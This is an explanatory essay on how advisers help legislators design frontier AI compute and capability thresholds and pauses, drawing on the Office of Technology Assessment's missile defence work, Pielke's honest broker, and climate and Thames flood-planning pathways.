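# How technical advisers inform legislators on frontier AI thresholds and pauses

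## Thresholds, pauses and the people who advise legislators

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators who want to control it have mostly considered two instruments, thresholds and pauses. A threshold is a measurable line that, when crossed, triggers a legal duty, a review or a stop. A pause is a halt to the training, internal use or release of some class of models, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Few legislators have the technical knowledge to design either one, so they depend on technical advisers, who include their own staff, university scientists and the companies that build the models.

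An adviser can set out several options with their likely consequences and leave the choice to the legislator, a role the political scientist Roger Pielke calls the honest broker. An adviser can also recommend one option and argue for it. Advisers faced this choice long before AI, but frontier AI makes it harder because the technology changes within months and the developers hold most of the evidence.

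### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group, defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a value and subjects whoever exceeds the value to more scrutiny. A legislator writing one therefore has to choose the quantity, the value and the duty it triggers, and also decide who may change them later. Other fields of law also use thresholds. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties.

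For AI, the quantity can describe the developer, the resources used to build the model, the model's abilities or its reach. Revenue and headcount are easy to look up, but a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a threshold based on company size also covers large firms that are only experimenting with AI. Resources can be measured in computation or in money, as in a 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, that set its threshold at $100 million. A capability threshold uses test results, such as how well a model finds flaws in software. It closely matches concerns about misuse, provided people can agree on which tests to trust. A threshold based on reach could follow the European Union's law on online platforms, which puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users.

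Most AI thresholds so far use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform while a model learns from its data. By the usual rule of thumb, given in the teaching page *Scaling Laws*, this is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 2 trillion parameters and 25 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (25 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^26 operations. In the forum discussion *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a contributor considers 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together can perform about 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of full speed for three months, or nearly 8 million seconds, the chips would also perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. That is three times the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded,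 and thirty times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The timing of a measurement matters as much as its accuracy. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model only once there is one to test, and can count users only after release. A law cannot sensibly impose duties on training if nobody knows until after release whether the model is covered. Different people can also check different quantities. The operator of a data centre can observe compute, and independent testers can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, may not know how many people use it. A legislator's choice of quantity therefore determines whom the legislator has to rely on for evidence.

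The question of who may later change a threshold gets less attention than the number chosen, and probably deserves more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* urges lawmakers to provide for changing what a threshold measures as well as its value. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, leaves nearly everything to later decisions. In it, President Trump gave agencies 60 days to define a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities, through a classified testing process. Developers may volunteer to give the government 30 days with a model before it goes to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies draw the criteria narrowly.

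### Kinds of pause

A pause also needs a threshold to define which models it covers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes a compute limit as the trigger for a pause, with an expert panel that meets regularly to revise it as training methods improve. People use "pause" for measures that otherwise have little in common.

A fixed-term moratorium ends on a set date. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple version in which developers train nothing beyond a set level for at least the next few months. The term can also run separately for each model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post; the company's own wait is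 shorter and applies before it uses a new model to build the next one. A date is easy to write into law, but it may arrive before the safety work that the delay was meant to allow is finished.

A conditional stop lasts until a specified condition is met. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the developer OpenAI, proposed limits of this kind. As Kaplan (2026) summarises the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limit would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. This is an if-then policy, a rule that fixes in advance which action follows from which observation. It depends heavily on whoever decides that the milestone has been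 reached, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki named nobody for the job.

An emergency order is narrower, and an official issues it against a particular developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The administration has already done something similar without that bill. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, the Congressional Research Service reports.

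Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without necessarily halting it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the compute companies use to make models more capable, by law or by voluntary commitment. A rule that makes developers hold back finished models for longer safety tests differs from pacing because it does not slow capability growth, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains. A release delay may satisfy a legislator who worries about the public misusing a model, but it does little for one who worries about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing further AI systems, because the developer can keep using the model internally.

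### What is fact and what is judgement

Which models a threshold would catch is a factual question, and the answer can be surprising. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold at that value would miss those models. The same report shows that a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the company's o3, although o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. This is because o3 gained much of its ability in a later stage of training, which pretraining loss does not measure.

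A legislator can't determine from any of this whether o3 should have been stopped, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable and what is worth giving up to reduce it. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act defines a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Experts can estimate the chance that a model causes such an event, but they have no special authority on whether the casualty threshold should be 50 rather than 5 or 5,000.

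Most real disputes mix the two, and the mixture is hard to see from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would forbid training above a set amount of compute, which is 10^24 operations in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. This thousandfold range presumably reflects both different beliefs about what a model of a given size could do and different tolerances for danger, but the numbers alone do not show how much each contributes. Researchers also disagree about whether to use compute thresholds at all. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some support well-designed thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only in combination with more direct measures of risk.

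Values also shape definitions that look purely technical. A rule that restricts compute for "capabilities activities" has to define which activities count, and Westover and Sheffield say openly that they would rather count harmless work by mistake than let through work that speeds up AI. That preference is sensible for someone who thinks fast progress is the main danger, but someone more worried about lost medical research would draw the boundary elsewhere. A legislator who copies the definition into a bill also adopts the preference, perhaps without noticing.

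### Who advises, who pays and what they can see

Personal and committee staff are closest to the decision. They are paid by the legislature and work for a member or a party. In Congress they are also stretched. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, while Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. On AI, staff mostly see what others bring them. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes aides who arrive knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI.

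Seconded fellows, often paid by private or industry funders, bring technical training into these offices for a limited time. Wagstaff (2026), who had spent nearly two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes analysing AI bills for a senator and meeting companies and agencies in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*. Fellows are in short supply, and Wagstaff counts 36 congressional fellows from one large science programme for about 90 openings. Fellows see closely how a bill takes shape but have no special access to developers' internal data. Critics object that many fellowships have links to the technology industry.

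Legislative research services run on public money, and their staff must be nonpartisan. The main American ones are the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office, whose technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* recounts that a 1970 law gave CRS specialists the job of judging whether proposals were advisable, as well as projecting their results and presenting alternatives. In 2004, CRS managers ordered staff to be neutral in public, and analysts complained that this meant reaching no conclusions at all. The service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is similarly cautious. It describes approaches built on safety, security or faster innovation and says that Congress might combine them, but it chooses none. CRS also writes about 2,500 confidential memos a year,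 some of which may well be blunter.

Expert panels answer questions from a government, parliament or international body. Their members usually keep their university or company jobs, and they see published research plus whatever officials and developers agree to show them. Witnesses at hearings normally work for someone other than the legislature. A committee invites them and can choose people whose views it already knows.

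Think tanks and research nonprofits rely on grants and donations. Most work from public information, but a few get more access to developers. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, takes no payment from developers but accepts access to their models and free use of them. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data over about 11 weeks and interview employees. Anthropic then redacted parts of the findings, limiting what METR could share, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

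AI developers have the most information about frontier models, but they also have an obvious interest in what legislators decide. According to Transformer, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million. These figures cover lobbying on all subjects, not only AI. Company briefings fill much of the gap left by the lack of independent expertise. Congress cannot easily hire its own experts, because the same companies pay salaries it could not match.

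Rapid progress makes all of this worse. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a threshold that fits when a committee holds its hearing may fit badly by the time of the vote. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that policy makers struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the frontier companies. Voluntary pauses are also hard for outsiders to verify. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date.

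It is not obvious whether legislators decide better under these conditions with several options or with one recommended threshold. A set of options can show legislators where the value judgements lie and give them alternatives when one threshold goes out of date. But it takes time to read, which understaffed offices lack, and an adviser without inside evidence may be unable to say what each option would do. A single threshold is quicker to turn into law, but the number in the statute can look like a measurement while reflecting the adviser's own tolerance for risk or a developer's commercial interest.

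## The Office of Technology Assessment and the honest broker

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after years of complaints that lawmakers had to take the executive branch's word on technical matters. The office's job was to lay out options and leave the choice to members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, it produced about 750 assessments and other papers before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

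### How a study came about

Only a committee chair, the office's governing board, or the director, after consulting the board, could request an OTA study. The board's voting members were six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, so neither party could carry a vote alone. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents.

Staff then carried out the study and panels of outside experts reviewed it, as AIP's *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* explains. The board had to approve a full assessment before its release. *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a 1984 critique by the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that an assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 to 300 pages and cost an average of $500,000. The office also issued background papers, which did not need the board's approval, an exemption that later caused trouble.

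The practice of listing options came from the 1972 act, which required the office to identify alternative programmes for reaching a goal and to compare their effects. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, contrasted this with the National Academies, whose expert panels generally try to agree on one recommendation. He argued that many members of Congress don't want to be told what to do and would rather see the pros and cons of each option.

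The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* gives an example from 1980, when Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives so that police could trace a bomb. Manufacturers told members that the markers were expensive and useless. OTA found that the markers could help investigators but had real safety and cost problems, and it described several courses Congress could take. Congress decided against the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but members did not have to rely on the manufacturers' word.

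The office gave definite answers to purely factual questions. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to find officials who leaked secrets. OTA concluded that the machines detect stress but cannot reliably show whether lying caused it. Congress then imposed a moratorium on the expansion while it considered the evidence.

### The missile defence studies

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research that would eventually make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and Congress had to decide how much to spend on weapons that were mostly still designs. OTA had already commissioned a background paper from the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, when two senators on the Foreign Relations Committee asked for it as soon as possible.

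*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) examined lasers and other beam weapons that would destroy missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the rocket motors are burning. Carter had full access to classified studies, but the designs were too vague to analyse in the detail possible for a real weapon. Some conclusions still followed from basic physics. The American MX missile burned for three minutes and reached an altitude of about 200 kilometres before its motors stopped. Studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile of similar size, carrying 25% less payload, could finish burning in under a minute at 80 to 90 kilometres, inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot penetrate. The Soviet Union could therefore counter the new defence by building faster-burning missiles.

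Carter's first conclusion was that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect for public expectations or national policy to rest on. The paper left the question of less-than-perfect defences much more open. It discussed six goals they might serve, including protecting missile silos and saving some lives, and raised objections to several of them. It then discussed eight side effects, including a matching Soviet defence. Carter wrote that whether it was worth defending against limited nuclear strikes depended on deeply held views about nuclear weapons.

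The board ordered a full assessment in March 1984, and the House Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees also requested one. The Office of Technology Assessment published the resulting report, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, in 1985, aiming to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. The report's advisory panel of 21 included Carter, the former Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, scientists from the weapons laboratories, and executives from the weapons makers Lockheed and Martin Marietta. The office presented both sides' arguments together. For example, supporters of SDI said it had brought the Soviets back to arms talks, while many critics thought it had merely given them a face-saving excuse to return.

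Congress's immediate decision was about research, and the office described five programmes that Congress could fund. The programmes differed in how much they would strain the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which tightly restricted missile defences.

| Option | What the programme would do | Consequence for the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| SDI as proposed | Research advanced weapons as fast as the technology allows and decide in the 1990s whether to develop them | Officially none before that decision, but some planned tests raised doubts |
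| Early deployment | Deploy existing technology soon and add to it in steps | Most versions would abandon it |
| Intermediate deployment | Work on weapons that could be ready by the early to mid-1990s | Probably abandons it, perhaps after trying to renegotiate |
| Limited funding | Research advanced weapons with far less money and no date for a decision | Avoids tests of doubtful legality |
| Combination | Research advanced weapons and keep older types of interceptor available, again with less money than SDI | Avoids tests of doubtful legality |

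The office also stated what a supporter of each programme had to believe. Supporters of early deployment had to value even a modest defence highly. Supporters of SDI had to believe that advanced weapons were promising enough to justify moving quickly, while supporters of limited funding did not have to believe that anyone would know within a few years whether they were. A member could start from a belief about the technology or the Soviets and find the programme that matched it.

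The office also warned that vigorous research could look like a commitment to deploy. To prevent that, it wanted a clear threshold that Congress could cross only by an explicit decision, not by failing to object. An AI threshold that lets training continue unless an official intervenes can also be crossed through inaction.

OTA was still accused of bias. The Heritage Foundation said part of the office had put the political goal of discrediting SDI ahead of objective analysis, and that Carter's paper revealed highly sensitive information. It noted that experts from the SDI office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had questioned the paper's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on SDI "pernicious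 and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, later defended the office, saying that the technology clearly would not work as claimed and the office had said so. The Congressional Research Service collects these complaints and defences, which are mostly about whether the office was right or fair about the technology. The list of five programmes drew much less criticism, though perhaps only because fewer people cared about it.

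### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes four roles for an expert that can help classify OTA's work. Pielke illustrates them with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. A pure scientist explains nutrition and takes no interest in where the visitor goes. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open, as a hotel concierge would. An issue advocate recommends a particular restaurant. An honest broker provides a guide to all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose.

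The roles that fit depend on whether the people involved agree on what they value and whether the relevant knowledge is fairly certain. If both conditions hold, facts can more or less settle the matter. People who hear that a tornado is coming all want to survive, so they only need to know where it is heading, and a pure scientist or an arbiter can serve them well. If either condition fails, more facts will not produce agreement. Pielke's example is abortion, where hardly anyone would change sides because of a new scientific finding. An expert who wants to help with that kind of decision has to act as an advocate to narrow the choice or as a broker to widen it.

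Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy. He warns against hidden advocacy, in which experts claim to report only the science while steering their audience towards a policy they favour. Opponents then have to attack the science to resist the policy, so an argument about values becomes an argument about data. Over time, people also stop trusting the experts on questions the experts could answer.

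By these definitions, OTA acted as an arbiter on polygraphs and as a broker on the five research programmes. Carter's paper is harder to classify. Its forecast that a near-perfect shield was very unlikely is an arbiter's finding, but its conclusion that national policy should not rest on such a shield also depends on how much a small chance of success is worth. Most people would probably accept that conclusion, and Carter stated it openly, but it gave opponents who disliked it a reason to attack the physics.

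An arbiter can say which models a compute threshold such as 10^26 would catch, but not whether the law should use it. Suppose a committee agrees to cover every model above a certain level of ability, and settles how many harmless models it is willing to burden to catch a dangerous one. The committee has then settled its values, but training compute is still an uncertain guide to ability, because developers have found ways to improve models without using more of it. An adviser would therefore still do better to compare compute, capability and spending thresholds, and to explain which models each would miss. A witness who simply testifies that the science supports 10^26 is a hidden advocate, possibly without realising it.

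A proposal for a pause fails both of Pielke's tests, because people disagree about how to weigh a possible catastrophe against delayed medicines and lost income, and nobody knows with much confidence what developers elsewhere would do in the meantime. An arbiter can still settle some questions, such as whether a bill's wording would stop a company from using its existing models internally. A legislator deciding whether to support a pause can reasonably hear from brokers and open advocates, but should be suspicious of anyone who presents the answer as a technical result.

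### Can anyone be an honest broker?

Critics object that choosing which options go on the list is already a value judgement. In a report for the Wilson Center, Richard Sclove argued that OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity and hid the value judgements that go into framing a study. The missile defence report supports his point, since all five options were research programmes and none was to stop the research. The office explained that there was general agreement that the technologies deserved investigation. That may have been true in Washington in 1985, but someone who thought the whole enterprise dangerous would not have found their preferred policy on the list.

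The usual reply is that a broker can make its selection of options visible and let others contest it. A committee can ask for a missing option, and a panel whose members disagree about policy will notice many of the gaps. Climate researchers have extended this approach with the pathways model, in which both goals and means are open to revision. The broker keeps some power over the agenda, but opponents can dispute specific choices.

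Others object that no individual can be neutral, and they are surely right. Pielke largely accepts this and regards brokering as work for groups with varied views. OTA's history only partly supports that answer. The 1984 paper, which one person wrote and which went out without the board's approval, drew the fiercest criticism. But the office had a lasting reputation among Republicans for liberal bias despite an evenly split board and a mixed panel. The new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995 on the stated grounds that other agencies duplicated its work, and the chairman who made that case also praised its professionals.

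A long list of options can also excuse inaction. A legislator who does not want to act can point to five respectable options and ask for another study, and delay usually suits those who benefit from the current rules. A broker can reduce this danger by listing "do nothing" as an option, along with its consequences, and by stating when some of the other options will no longer be available. The polygraph case shows that legislators can also act before they have finished deciding. Their moratorium kept the options open, and Congress later drew on the same findings when it restricted polygraph tests by private employers. Still, a broker cannot make legislators choose, and an advocate with a draft bill is better placed to get a decision.

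### Reviving the office for AI

The 1972 act is still in force, so Congress could bring OTA back just by funding it. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats backed a request for $6 million to do so, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). Congress was then considering cuts to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had taken over part of OTA's work. CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reports that GAO officials warned the agency's technology assessments might end.

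In July 2026 NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology, offered two other designs. Its *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) proposes a congressional science and technology adviser with a small central office, and its *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) proposes writing GAO's existing technology team into law. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for a restored or redesigned OTA that would advise members on model capabilities, safety risks and compute thresholds. Its reason is that Congress should not depend on experts in the executive branch, whose priorities can change with each president.

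The most detailed proposal came on 29 October 2026, when four Democrats and one Republican in the House introduced a bill to rename the office the Congressional Office of Technology. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer, sponsor Sean Casten admits that he is confident about energy technologies but much less so about cybersecurity. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that any member or committee could request technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to answer within 14 days. Major assessments would need the board's approval. The board would try to balance the number of assessments requested by each party, and the office could appoint outside scientists and engineers for up to a year.

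The bill specifies no funding, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* reports that the latest request was for $6 million. Zach Graves, who has argued for a revival since 2018, told Transformer that an equivalent of the old office would now cost closer to $100 million a year. The bill also had only about two months to pass before the session ended, when unpassed bills lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, which may help a new version, but incoming committee leaders are already protecting their jurisdiction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of them are lobbying against a select panel on AI.

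The old office's pace would not suit frontier AI. The full missile defence assessment took about 18 months from the board's order, and the office did not publish the more detailed technical evaluation, in *SDI* (1988), until May of that year. By comparison, the June 2026 executive order gave agencies 60 days to define a covered frontier model. Faster work is possible. Germany's parliament still has its own technology assessment office, and Transformer notes that a German parliamentary study of generative AI appeared six months after ChatGPT launched.

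Fourteen days is enough to answer many of the questions an arbiter would get, such as which released models a draft threshold would cover. It is probably too short to compare several kinds of pause and have people with opposing views check the comparison. The quick answers would also skip the board, as Carter's paper did, so a blunt reply on a contested bill could revive the old accusations of bias.

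Even if the office worked quickly, it would still have trouble getting evidence. Carter could see classified studies because the government was running the programme, but private companies hold the most important data on frontier AI. The bill might preserve the board's subpoena power because it amends the 1972 act. However, an evenly divided board would need votes from both parties to issue a subpoena, and a developer could contest it for longer than the two weeks the office has to reply.

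## Climate assessments and the mapping of pathways

All five programmes in the 1985 missile defence report were based on the assumption that the research should continue. Climate researchers have since developed a form of advice that examines the goal as well as the ways of reaching it. It grew out of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body in which scientists review climate research for governments. The panel's rule is to be policy-relevant without being policy-prescriptive. This rule is fairly easy to follow when describing physical changes such as melting ice, but much harder when governments ask what they could do about them.

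In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) tried to explain how experts could follow the rule and still be useful. Ottmar Edenhofer is an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's Working Group III, which assesses ways to limit emissions, and Martin Kowarsch is a philosopher. In their "pragmatic-enlightened model", researchers act as mapmakers who describe several pathways, each made up of a policy goal, the means to reach it and the expected consequences, and politicians act as navigators who choose among them.

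### Who sets the goal

Edenhofer and Kowarsch begin with two older models that they think are still the most common. In the technocratic model, researchers choose both the goal and the means, and politicians turn the result into law. The manuscript version of the article, *Cartography of policy paths* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015), gives the example of economists who conclude from a cost-benefit analysis that the world should limit warming to 1.5 °C and then prescribe the means, which might include nuclear power, bioenergy on a massive scale and reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. In the decisionist model, politicians choose the goal, say 2 °C at the lowest cost, and researchers work out how to reach it.

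Under the technocratic model, an expert's opinion about what matters can pass for a scientific finding, which is the hidden advocacy Pielke describes. Edenhofer and Kowarsch raise two objections to the decisionist model, which looks safer and which many legislators would probably say describes how they already use experts. First, researchers cannot pick the best means without making value judgements of their own. Even a word like "risk" or "efficiency" implies a view about which losses count. Second, the model gives researchers no part in discussing the goal, so once politicians have settled on 2 °C, nobody has the job of telling them if it was a bad choice.

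### How a side effect can change the goal

The pragmatic-enlightened model builds on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people find out what a goal is worth partly by learning what it takes to reach it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which governments agree to keep warming below 2 °C at the lowest cost, using carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. Energy companies respond by using a lot of bioenergy, which is energy from crops and other plant matter, and at first the world seems to be meeting the goal cheaply.

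Growing that much plant matter takes land, however. Farmers clear forests for energy crops, which releases greenhouse gases and may cancel some of the benefit. Food prices may also rise. On the other hand, the air is cleaner because power stations burn less fossil fuel, and countries may depend less on imported energy.

Researchers now have to add food security, which nobody mentioned at the start, to the list of goals and look for other means with milder side effects. If even the best available means do serious harm, governments may have to reconsider the 2 °C goal. Researchers cannot decide how much warming to accept in order to avoid a given amount of hunger, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch leave that to fair democratic procedures. The Potsdam Institute's *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments* (2015) says that society has to ask what sacrifices it is willing to make.

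A legislator could go through the same process with an AI pause. Suppose a committee wants to stop all training above some level of capability, and its advisers report that enforcement would need inspectors in large data centres around the world. The committee might look for a less intrusive way to enforce the pause or settle for a less ambitious goal. Under the decisionist model, its advisers would simply have designed the inspections.

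### Three stages and several pathways

In the first stage of an assessment of this kind, researchers define the problem together with the people it affects. If those people disagree about what the problem is, the researchers examine more than one version. In the second stage, they identify possible means and trace the consequences of each, in numbers where possible and otherwise in words. They then publish several pathways, along with the assumptions and value judgements behind them. Public debate and a political decision follow, but neither is part of the assessment. In the third stage, after a government has acted, researchers study the policy's actual effects, and their findings feed into the next assessment.

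Edenhofer and Kowarsch think that value judgements can be examined rationally, but they don't think researchers should simply announce the best pathway. They argue that nobody can know which is best before comparing the consequences, and that on large environmental questions the uncertainty is usually too great to be sure even afterwards. They also have a political reason, which may matter more to legislators. A minister who has seen several workable pathways can no longer claim that science left only one choice, or use disagreement among scientists as an excuse for doing nothing.

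Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge that their model is close to Pielke's honest broker. They say it goes further because researchers use what they learn about the means to re-examine the goal, and check the results once the policy is in force. In Pielke's restaurant example, a mapmaker would add to the guide that the good restaurants are all an hour's walk away, so that the visitor could decide whether to cook instead. In the manuscript version, they also insist that researchers should leave any compromise between the options to politicians. The difference between the two models may be small in practice, since the Office of Technology Assessment already told members what they would have to believe to support each programme, which is a good part of what a mapmaker does.

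### What Working Group III did in 2014

In its 2007 report, the IPCC explored ways to cut emissions but did not recommend a goal. Working Group III went further in its 2014 report by comparing different levels of ambition, again without recommending one. It drew on large sets of computer scenarios with different policies, timing and available technologies, so a government could look up how delay would change the task. The group also examined some side benefits of climate policy in more detail than before, and it included a chapter on ethics so that readers could see the value judgements.

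Edenhofer and Kowarsch say only that their model guided this work "to some extent". Edenhofer helped lead the work, so they are not neutral judges of it, but they are fairly frank about its gaps. They wanted later reports to tie the pathways more closely to the political positions people hold, and to compare more systematically the world at 1.5, 2 and 3.5 °C of warming. That would mean merging Working Group III with the group that studies climate damage. Until then, one volume covers what a stricter limit would cost and another covers the harm it would prevent. The third stage was also weak, because researchers had published little on what existing climate policies had achieved. Some governments strongly oppose such reviews.

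Governments don't agree on when an assessment becomes prescriptive, either. The IPCC has long used a diagram showing how risks grow with each degree of warming. A reviewer for the American government thought an early version came too close to telling governments what to do, while a German reviewer of a later one wanted more discussion of 2 °C. During the approval of the 2014 report, Britain proposed removing the dotted lines from a new version so that it would look neutral. An adviser who draws a line at 10^26 on a chart of AI models can expect the same argument, and so can the AI panels that governments have modelled on the IPCC.

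### Planning the next step in advance

An IPCC report describes the choice as it looks in the year of publication. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) use "pathway" in a second sense, to mean a sequence of measures in which each new one takes over when the previous one stops working well enough. They developed the method for water management, where planners have to build structures that last for decades without knowing how high the sea will rise.

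Planners first define success in terms they can measure. For the lower Rhine delta in the Netherlands, Haasnoot and colleagues set targets of no floods for a century and water shortages about once in ten years. Planners then test each possible measure against many scenarios to find its tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the target. The date when this happens, called the measure's "sell-by date", varies with the scenario. A rough estimate is enough, for example about 50 years from now, at the earliest 40 and at the latest 60.

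The result looks like a metro map, in which each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point and stations mark where planners can change to another line. A scorecard lists the costs and side effects of each route. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that current management of the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake, would suffice for about 30 more years, and that improvements could add another ten. They also found that some choices rule out others. If the government prevented floods with bigger pumps and kept the lake at its present level, it could not raise the lake to store more fresh water for droughts.

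To know when to switch pathways, planners choose signposts, which are pieces of information they will monitor, such as the sea level. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which they have to act. They also prepare their response in advance so that they don't have to invent one during a crisis. The response might protect the existing plan or correct it, but if the plan's assumptions no longer hold, the planners start again. The if-then policies that some people propose for AI are a simple case, often with a single trigger and a single response.

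### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used this kind of plan since 2012. The Environment Agency closes the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, against storm tides, and it maintains 330 kilometres of walls and embankments with its partners. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and covers residential property worth £321 billion. The agency reviews the evidence every five years and updates the plan every ten. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes a review that used ten indicators, from sea level to the number of people living on the floodplain. In the higher climate scenario, the sea in the estuary could rise by up to 1.15 metres by 2100.

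The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the agency and its partners have to do |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some defences downstream of the Barrier by about 30 to 60 cm, and choose one of seven options for the Barrier's future |
| 2050 | Raise some upstream defences by about 50 cm, and have land ready for a new barrier |
| 2070 | Have the chosen option working, and raise downstream defences by a further 100 to 150 cm |
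| 2090 | Raise some upstream defences by another 50 cm |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with two sets of gates and with locks for ships |

The seven options include upgrading the present Barrier, creating areas that can hold floodwater, and building a new barrier further downstream. Four have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. Until the agency chooses, it has to secure land for all the options, because otherwise someone could build on the best site before 2040.

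If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency will bring the dates forward but leave the heights unchanged. AI legislation could work the same way. Legislators would decide in advance what a developer must do at each level of danger, and each requirement would take effect when evidence showed that its level had been reached. They would not have to reopen the whole argument with every new model, though they would still have to agree on how to measure the danger.

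The number of Barrier closures is one of the plan's clearest signposts. Brand and Haigh put the limit at an average of 50 a year, because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. The plan has already changed in response to evidence. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought forward the deadline for raising upstream defences from 2065 to 2050 and the choice about the Barrier from 2050 to 2040. The agency had originally favoured two options, but its review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer, so it kept every option open. If an adviser had persuaded ministers to commit to a favourite in 2012, they would have saved some planning work but might have bought the wrong barrier.

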